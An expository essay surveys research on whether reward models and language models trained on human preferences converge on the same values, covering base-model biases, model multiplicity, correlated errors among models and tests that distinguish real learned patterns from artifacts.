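Agreement among learners is good evidence of a real pattern only if they would probably have disagreed without one. Suppose there are ten equally plausible accounts of someone's values, and four learners pick the same one. If nothing in the data favored any account and each learner picked independently, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,000. If one account did stand out in the data, the chance might be 90%. The agreement would then favor a real pattern by 900 to 1. But if the learners had similar biases, they might agree 60% of the time even without a real pattern, and their agreement would favor one by only 1.5 to 1.

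Different learners might share a bias toward simple rules. Nearly everyone continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, and a thousand learners that favor short rules would do the same. But they would all be wrong if the numbers were the most pieces you can cut a disc into by joining one, two, three, four and five points on its edge with straight lines, because six points give 31. Huh and colleagues list this kind of bias among the causes of convergence, so convergence isn't independent evidence that the simple answer is correct.

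Today's networks have much else in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) presents evidence for convergence but acknowledges that models at the current scale cannot be trained on completely separate data. How much of the convergence comes from shared data and how much from a shared world remains an open question. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favor designs that suit the available hardware, which could make networks similar even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Any agreement about values among language models could likewise result from shared data and design choices.

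Training on human judgments can also make networks more alike. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine vision models before and after extra training to match human judgments of similarity. After this training, the representations of eight models had more in common with those of other models, and the average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258. This may be because people and networks had both picked up on the same structure in the world, or because the other models already partly reflected human judgments, since people chose and labeled many of the pictures that such models learn from.

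The theorem on natural latents avoids the problem of shared bias because it applies to any learner that meets its conditions, whatever the learner's biases. Wentworth and Lorell's figures for a biased coin also apply to a person choosing between two drinks. Suppose Alice watches Ana choose tea or coffee 1,000 times, and initially considers every rate of tea-drinking equally likely. On average, those choices leave only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which drink Ana will choose more often in her next 1,000. Any variable that fully explains the connection between the two sets of choices must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her usual drink, so learners that meet the conditions can't disagree much about it.

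Alice and Bob can still disagree about what Ana likes, because the theorem doesn't rule out reversed accounts like the earlier one of Leo. Where Alice's variable is "likes tea", Bob's could be "dislikes tea". Each variable determines the other, so the learners have the same concept by the theorem's standard, but Alice would serve Ana tea and Bob would serve her coffee.

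## Do reward models trained on the same preferences learn the same values?

Researchers can run a test similar to the Alice and Bob example on real learners by giving several of them the same human choices. Reward models suit this test well because a researcher can take base models from two companies, train both on the same comparisons with the same settings, and check whether the resulting reward models score answers similarly. If they don't, at least one of them has carried something over from its base model.

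### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any answer, so a test that compares two models on a few sample answers might miss the ones they score differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this by scoring every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the units of text a language model works with, including words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens in their vocabulary, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Sorting the tokens by score gives a complete ranking.

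Two reward models from a single developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love" and "wonder", and its lowest mostly to words for violence and cruelty. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and fragments of code near the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because these words often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If so, the models learned a real pattern in the comparisons, but not a judgment the raters meant to make about those groups.

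Christian and colleagues also compared ten reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 people had chosen between pairs of things such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread". Two reward models put a typical pair in the same order about 78% of the time, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed about 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Humans ranked "universe" first, while the models ranked it about 320th. Five models ranked "unconditional love" first, but one ranked "sports bra" first. The website's visitors saw pictures and weren't the raters who had trained the models, so some disagreement between the visitors and the models was to be expected, but the disagreement among the models is harder to explain.

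It wasn't clear from these ten models how much the base model mattered. The base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, but it explained little more of it once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The two factors are hard to separate because the three largest Gemma-based models were all near the top of the leaderboard.

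### "Freedom" and "love"

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two families in a larger study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. They used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, to score these words as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions were versions of "what is the greatest thing ever?" and half were versions of "what is the worst thing ever?"

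For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, both differences reversed. The two families' average ranks differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random rank from the family with the higher average would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

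Both families score communion words highly and differ only in degree, so it would be wrong to say that Llama-based models value freedom instead of love. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The results for agency, communion and care are more convincing because they reversed for negative questions. A model might score a word highly just because the word is common, and the team's earlier study had found signs of such a bias. But that would raise the word's score for both positive and negative questions. This may have happened with a second dictionary, which covers moral concerns. Gemma-based models ranked its words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so those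 results are little evidence of what the models treat as good.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave the same words. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the original pretrained versions, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model.

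They also used a mathematical link between language models and rewards. When developers train a language model to earn a reward r while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point, the ideal result is:

P_new(word) = P_old(word) × exp(β × r(word)) / Z

Here β controls how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

β × r(word) = log P_new(word) − log P_old(word) + log Z

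Because log Z is the same for every word, the difference between two models' log probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. But this difference can be huge for junk that neither model would ever write. The team therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (P_Llama + P_Gemma) × (log P_Llama − log P_Gemma)

If Llama gives a word a 50% chance and Gemma gives it 10%, the word scores about 0.48. If the chances are instead one in a billion and one in a trillion, the difference between their logarithms is over four times as large, but the score is practically zero. To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to favor ten words about authority, and the formula recovered all ten.

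Out of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma models with seven Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the gap is unlikely to be a quirk of small models.

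### Training on identical comparisons

The public reward models differed in size, developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same comparisons, with the same settings and the usual Bradley-Terry loss. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Other pairs were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

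In the Skywork run, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The ranks then leveled off, about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

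That plateau is weaker evidence of a permanent difference than it seems. Each step used 16 comparisons and the models went through the dataset twice, so from about step 4,800 onward they were seeing the same comparisons again. The runs with different numbers of comparisons are more informative. The gap shrank as the number grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The choice of dataset made little difference.

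Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons won't always be enough. The researchers trained a third reward model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. It favored communion words even more than the Gemma-based model did, and its gap from the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. In the Skywork run, the gap seemed if anything to widen. If the team had tested only Gemma and Llama, the two learners would have appeared to converge on values found in the data.

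The other result comes from two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. They still differed strikingly on agency and communion. But the training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the base model's leanings. The models also weren't equally accurate, ranking 23rd and 40th on RewardBench, so ordinary error could explain some of the difference.

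### Pattern or artifact?

The narrowing suggests that the comparisons contain some pattern that makes different learners more similar. The remaining gap depends on the base model, so it looks like an artifact of the learner. A simple calculation shows how both could be true.

Suppose two learners estimate how often people would choose an answer that praises freedom over one that praises love. One starts at 70% and the other at 30%, and each gives its starting estimate as much weight as 1,000 comparisons. The human raters are split evenly. After n relevant comparisons, the gap between the learners' estimates is 400 / (1,000 + n). The table shows how this gap, in percentage points, depends on how many of the comparisons are relevant.

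| Comparisons in training | All relevant | 1 in 100 relevant | 1 in 1,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 13,000 | 2.9 | 35 | 39 |
| 106,000 | 0.4 | 19 | 36 |
| 632,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 25 |

Neural networks don't update their estimates this neatly, but the calculation shows why a large dataset can leave a large gap between the two learners. Most comparisons used to train chatbots are about qualities such as correctness, clarity and safety, and few may bear on whether freedom matters more than love. If none do, the gap would never close and the two learners would predict the raters' choices equally well, so their difference would meet the definition of an artifact.

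There is some evidence that ordinary preference data contain little information about values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that language models express during training and found that widely used preference datasets barely changed them. Artificial datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers expressed clearly different values, could change them substantially, so the models were able to learn values from comparisons. Those experiments involved language models rather than reward models, though, and the base model can matter in other ways. The Qwen-based reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the Gemma-based and Llama-based models but didn't move toward those models.

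### From single words to whole answers

The word a reward model scores highest may not tell us much about how it scores answers in practice. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her aging parents. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" might still score an answer higher if it recommends staying. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit which questions they can study. They also trained only small models themselves, and followed just two dimensions of value through training. In an earlier study, they searched for high-scoring answers of several words and found some of the same patterns, but didn't test them formally.

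Other researchers have found that the base model affects how reward models score complete answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models favor text written by their own base model or its relatives slightly more than other reward models do. The effect remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested newer reward models, including two of similar size trained by the same process from different base models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the Llama-based model favored the user's answer 31% of the time and the Qwen-based model 24%. But the Llama-based model was better at matching confidence to correctness, with a correlation of 0.35 compared with 0.18. The base model therefore affects how a reward model scores agreement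 with the user and honesty about uncertainty.

All five reward models in that study also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. The researchers reduced this bias by removing one direction from each model's internal representation of an answer, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Since the bias could be reduced without affecting accuracy, it may be an artifact. But human raters may have preferred confident answers, and the benchmark may contain too few hedged answers for the change to affect accuracy.

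### Tact and honesty during training

The base model's influence can also persist in language models after preference training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied situations such as telling a friend what you thought of her cake. A speaker who thinks it deserves one star out of five might say "terrible", which is informative, or "not amazing", which is kinder. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two in a certain way.

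They trained two base models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Sensibly enough, the dataset that emphasized instruction-following and truthfulness produced more informative models than the one that emphasized harmlessness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did under both datasets and both methods, and their overall profiles didn't converge with training.

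One estimate did converge, the one for how much the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind. With the training method that used a separate reward model, it ended near 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 in all four combinations. With the other method, it ended near 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The four combinations that agreed all used the same reward model, which was built on Llama, so the agreement could have come from that reward model instead of from the human preferences.

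The weights also depend on the researchers' model of how a polite speaker chooses words, just as an inferred reward depends on the assumed planner. Murthy and colleagues took the speaker model from research on humans, and note that its goals may not be the ones that best explain a language model's choices.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the finetuning data between two language models and measured 32 biases in reasoning, such as anchoring. The models' patterns of bias grouped more by base model than by finetuning data, but both groupings were loose. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by finetuning data scored 0.03.

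### Changing only the random seed

Gemma, Llama and Qwen learned from text collected by different companies, so their leanings might be real patterns in that text, even if they are artifacts relative to the preference comparisons. A stricter test would use base models with the same design, trained on text from the same source.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Helping or Herding?* with T5, an older Google language model. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's initial settings and which passages of text it trains on. For each task, they then trained each copy five times on the same human judgments, using different seeds, to produce 25 reward models of each size.

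The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the kind they had trained on. The largest ones averaged 69.2% accuracy at judging an assistant's replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 newly written replies, they chose different ones more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance, and some of the replies may have been nearly tied. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. Disagreement also grew when the researchers trained a language model to score highly on one of the reward models, because the language model's answers became less like those in the original data.

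Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines it as the existence of many equally good models that differ in individual predictions or other properties, and lists random seeds and uninformative data among its causes. The models that perform nearly as well as the best one are called the Rashomon set, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that their explanations often conflict, as well as their predictions. Christian and colleagues think their result goes further, because the difference between Llama and Gemma is consistent across versions and sizes, whereas differences between seeds are haphazard.

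Even the random seed used in the last stage of training can affect a reward model's scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models with the same base model and the same comparisons gave substantially different scores to the same answers. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the models differed by more than the harmless additive constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined. These differences may not have changed which answer scored higher, since one model can use a wider range of scores than another.

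Developers can reduce such differences by combining several reward models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Assistants trained for helpfulness also overused stock formats.

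A tendency that reward models share can be harder to recognize when it concerns opinions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the survey answers of different social groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model, but the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Averaging the models' scores would still favor those groups, whether the pattern came from the human raters or from a bias the models shared.

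## Do language models from different developers share values, and what would that show?

The Llama and Gemma experiment kept the human comparisons fixed and changed only the base model. Finished assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ in much more than the base model, because each developer selects its own training text, hires its own raters and writes its own guidelines. If these assistants still make similar choices, the reason could be a pattern in human behavior that they all learned, or something else that their developers have in common.

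Most of the studies below treat a model's values as consistent patterns in what it chooses, advises or writes, not as its predictions about what people approve of.

### Similar choices across developers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". There were 500 outcomes, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, then gave every outcome a score with an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers:

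P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ has the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The more capable a model was, the more accurately these scores predicted its choices, something no set of scores could do well if the choices were haphazard. Circular preferences, like the car buyer's, fell below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also had scores more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from overlapping text.

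*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found even closer agreement on everyday dilemmas. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models then chose among the actions. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and these counts had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

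This comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people. Each person answered about 107 questions and most models answered 15,000, so chance had a much larger effect on the people's profiles. Matching profiles can also hide disagreement. If two models each choose the benevolent action in 60 out of 100 questions, there could be as few as 20 questions where both choose it. But the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the people's average, so the models seem to have learned something about which values people favor overall.

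A larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), found that models differed from people in a consistent direction. While building a dataset called Community Alignment, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in how traditional or secular they were, or in whether they stressed security or self-expression. For instance, one answer to someone grieving might offer the comfort of faith and another point out that healing takes time. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests, and used GPT-4o to judge which values those answers expressed.

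People in every country varied widely, with most near the middle of both scales. In English, all 21 models gave almost exclusively secular and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. Some of the variation among people was probably due to chance, since each person saw only 20 of the 60 requests. But chance can't explain why all the models fell on the same side of the human average.

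### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied whether models give similar answers to requests with no single right answer. They gave 100 such requests to 25 models, collected 50 answers to each request from each model, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

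The main difficulty is estimating how similar the answers would have been anyway. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In their reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline. They found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. That doesn't explain all of it, because the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

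Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody measured how similar people's answers would be to each other. In the data they reanalyzed, about 90% of the models' answers about time mentioned a river, but people have used that metaphor since Heraclitus. The models' answers may be less varied than people's, or the models may have accurately learned how people answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

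### Different choices when principles conflict

Models differ more when a request forces them to choose between two values that developers want them to have. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value.

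At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Some values varied by developer. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI models efficiency. Models from the same developer could still differ widely on other values, such as business effectiveness.

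These figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult and rewrote many of them to push the model toward one side. This also helps reconcile the results with those of Huang and colleagues, because two models can favor benevolence equally often across thousands of ordinary dilemmas and still disagree about the cloud computing paragraph.

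Developers' guidelines may explain some of the disagreement. On requests where OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, all five were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the company's published guidelines, depending on the comparison. The exact factor is uncertain because the AI judges that checked compliance agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that many of these requests exposed contradictions or gaps in the guidelines. If the guidelines don't settle what a model should do, its answer has to depend on something else, such as its base model or the examples it trained on.

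Models' answers also depend on the language of the request. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that the models leaned less strongly toward secular and self-expressive answers in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English. In Hindi, some gave more answers that stressed tradition and security. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models' moral judgments match people's well in some languages and poorly in others. Models that agree in English may therefore not agree in other languages. Different answers in different languages aren't necessarily errors, though, because people who write in Hindi may want different advice from people who write in English.

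### Answers that change with the form of the question

If a model's answers depend on how researchers ask, some of the agreement or disagreement between models may come from the test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer choices, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. Someone might therefore be able to make a model appear to hold a particular country's views by changing the format.

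Khan and colleagues also challenged a result from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues estimated from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, first on a four-point scale and then on a five-point scale with a neutral option. GPT-4o favored some countries over others on the four-point scale but chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale.

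The neutral answers make the ten-to-one figure hard to interpret. It describes what the model does when it has to choose, and may be a poor guide to what it would do if it could decline. The neutral answers don't prove that the original ranking was an illusion, though. A person who says that tea and coffee are equally good might still take tea nine times out of ten, and GPT-4o's training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal.

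The values a model appears to hold can also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared two ways of inferring a model's values from 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In the short version, the model chose what to do. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those based on its most important values first. The two methods gave only weakly correlated rankings of values, and training the models to follow human preferences improved the correlation only modestly. The models were all small, and the order of arguments may be a poor measure of importance, since a writer can save the best argument for last. Even so, two models that agree on multiple-choice questions might not give similar advice in longer answers.

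Huang and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. Across five wordings of each prompt, the models' choices in the dilemmas varied by only about 2.5% of their average, while their answers to a standard questionnaire about values varied by 9.3%. Concrete dilemmas therefore seem to give steadier results than direct questions, although rewording a prompt is a milder change than adding a neutral option. But the models' choices in the dilemmas correlated at only 0.32 with their questionnaire answers. The correlation for people was also low, at 0.41, so a gap between stated values and choices isn't unique to machines.

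Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in narrower settings, and they don't conclude that such tests are worthless. The format also affects comparisons between models. If two models both tend to pick the first option, they will seem to share values whenever researchers ask each question in only one order. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this by asking in both orders, but they still required every model to choose one of the options.

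### Common causes of agreement

Models that still agree after a change of format could do so for several reasons besides a pattern in human behavior. The most obvious is overlapping training text, since developers collect much of the same public text from the internet. That text records human behavior, so models that agree because of it may have found a real pattern in what people write. But the pattern may not describe people who seldom write online, because they contribute little of the text.

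Models also learn from one another's output, because developers sometimes train a new model on answers written by an older one and the internet now contains a great deal of machine-written text. Jiang and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the similarities they found. Such connections can be hard for outsiders to detect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

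Machine-written answers can limit what developers learn from human raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to the same request, the set contained no traditional answer, or none that stressed security, in 60% to 80% of cases. A rater who would have preferred such an answer couldn't choose it. The next model would learn from comparisons that lack this preference, and every developer that collects comparisons this way would miss the same preferences.

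Similar designs and guidelines could also lead models to share values. Nearly all large language models use versions of one architecture, the transformer, and most developers train their assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers disagree about the main cause. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the text that base models learn from, while Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement to later training. Neither team tested its explanation by changing one cause and holding the others fixed.

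### How much evidence do ten agreeing models provide?

Suppose we want to know whether most people in a town approve of a new rule, and we start out thinking yes and no are equally likely. Each of ten models gives the right answer 80% of the time, and all ten answer yes. If their errors are independent, each answer multiplies the odds in favor of yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4, so together they raise the odds to 4^10, or about a million to one.

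Now suppose there is a probability s that all ten models simply repeat what they learned from one source, which is also right 80% of the time. Otherwise, their errors are independent. The odds that most people approve are then:

odds = [0.8s + (1 − s) × 0.8^10] / [0.2s + (1 − s) × 0.2^10]

| Chance of a shared source | Odds after ten models say yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 1% | 57 to 1 |
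| 10% | 8.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 4.1 to 1 |

One model alone would make the odds 4 to 1. If there is a 90% chance that all ten models share a source, the other nine barely change those odds. Even a 1% chance removes most of the apparent certainty, because ten independent models would hardly ever all be wrong together, but models with a shared source are all wrong whenever that source is wrong.

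In practice, models share some of their errors and not others. Researchers often summarize this with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten models count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from or contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Hard questions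 could make even independent judges fail together, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

More accurate models can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models made more mistakes but shared few of them with the leading models. Adding them to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Agreement between models that usually make different mistakes is therefore better evidence than agreement among the most accurate ones.

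Hossain and colleagues also tested whether preference training causes the shared errors. When they trained three open models this way, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This counts against preference training as the whole explanation, although developers of leading models train them far more extensively.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1.

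All of these studies used questions with a reference answer, so researchers could count errors. Questions about values often have no such answer, so nobody can calculate the effective number directly. The models may be more independent on such questions than on factual ones, but the similarities that Mazeika and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found give little reason to assume so.

### Agreement among models and a poor match to people

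Models can also agree with one another more than with the people they are supposed to have learned from. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge 500 moral cases and, for some, to say which principles applied, such as avoiding harm, honesty or keeping promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict about 88% or 89% of the time.

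Their reasons were less similar to people's. To compare two sets of principles, the researchers divided the number in both sets by the number in either. If one judge cites harm and honesty and another cites harm and respect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33. For everyday moral cases, the average overlap was 0.69 between the three leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. People therefore agreed with each other about reasons only slightly more than they agreed with the models. Someone who consulted only the leading models might conclude that each case had a fairly clear set of relevant principles, though there is little sign of one in the human answers. Only five people supplied those answers, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

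Sometimes models share a connection that is nearly absent from human judgments. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used sentences in which economic value was almost unrelated to how morally good people thought the behavior was, with a correlation of 0.05. Models from several developers tended to give higher moral ratings to sentences they rated higher in economic value. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.53 for one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

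A model's usual answers can match people's values poorly even when the model has learned those values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked single models to write four answers representing diverse values, without naming the values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. The models had learned to express these values but seldom did so unless asked for variety, so they agreed in ordinary use partly because they left out the same human values.

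## How can a learned value be tested for being an artifact?

Models can agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone doesn't show that a learned value comes from human behavior. Psychologists face a similar problem when they infer hidden quantities, such as a person's impatience, from choices in an experiment. Their checks also work for machines that learn values.

Suppose Maya answers 200 questions about money. Half offer her $20 now or $30 in a month, and she waits in 80 of those 100. The other half offer $20 now or $30 in six months, and she waits in only 20. One learner infers that Maya values money less the later it comes. Another infers that she values later money just as much but often overlooks delayed offers, especially distant ones. A helper using the first account would get her money sooner, while one using the second would point out the offers she was missing.

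### Comparing description lengths

A coin-flip model assumes no values and needs one bit per choice, or 200 bits for Maya's 200 choices. The discounting and overlooking models both give an 80% chance to her usual choice at each delay, so each needs about 144 bits for her answers. If stating their settings takes 6 and 8 bits respectively, the totals are 150 and 152 bits. Both totals are below 200, so both models count as real patterns, but the 2-bit difference favors discounting by only 4 to 1, and a different reference language could reverse it. Asking the same questions again wouldn't widen the gap, because both models give her answers the same probabilities.

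The coin flip is also too weak a baseline. A list of how often Maya waits at each delay takes about 151 bits in total and involves no values either. Her 200 answers therefore show that the delay matters to her choices, but not that a value explains them better than a list of habits.

A baseline of this kind performed best in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025). The paper analyzed seven datasets in which 594 people learned by trial and error which button went with each picture. The usual explanation is that people gradually learn a value for each button, which falls when the button turns out to be wrong, so they should avoid repeating their mistakes. People did avoid them when they had only a few pictures to learn, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, they did not do so in those sets. The best model combined short-term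 memory of what had worked with a habit that grew stronger whenever someone pressed a button, right or wrong.

Collins also showed by simulation that this combination can look like value learning in ordinary two-choice tasks, because memory leads people to the better option and they then repeat it out of habit. A researcher who compared value learning only with random choice could easily miss this. The result doesn't rule out some value learning alongside the other two processes.

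The same caution applies to language models. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for compressing people's choices between pairs of answers into written principles. A language model proposes principles, the method merges similar ones and tests them, and a language model then tries to reconstruct the choices from those that remain. Suppose ten principles take 1,500 bits to state and reproduce 80% of 10,000 choices. With corrections for the other 20%, the description takes about 8,700 bits, fewer than the 10,000 needed to record the choices directly. But if the language model could match 78% of the choices without any principles, corrections alone would take about 7,600 bits. The principles would then make the description about 1,100 bits longer, and most of the apparent success would come from the model that reads them.

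### Fitting the learner to shuffled choices

Many learners return an estimate even when the data are noise. A researcher can check for this by repeatedly shuffling Maya's answers among the questions and refitting the learner. In the shuffled data, she would seem to wait about half the time at both delays, so a sound learner should save almost no bits. If it still estimated that she was very impatient, that estimate would be an artifact of the learner.

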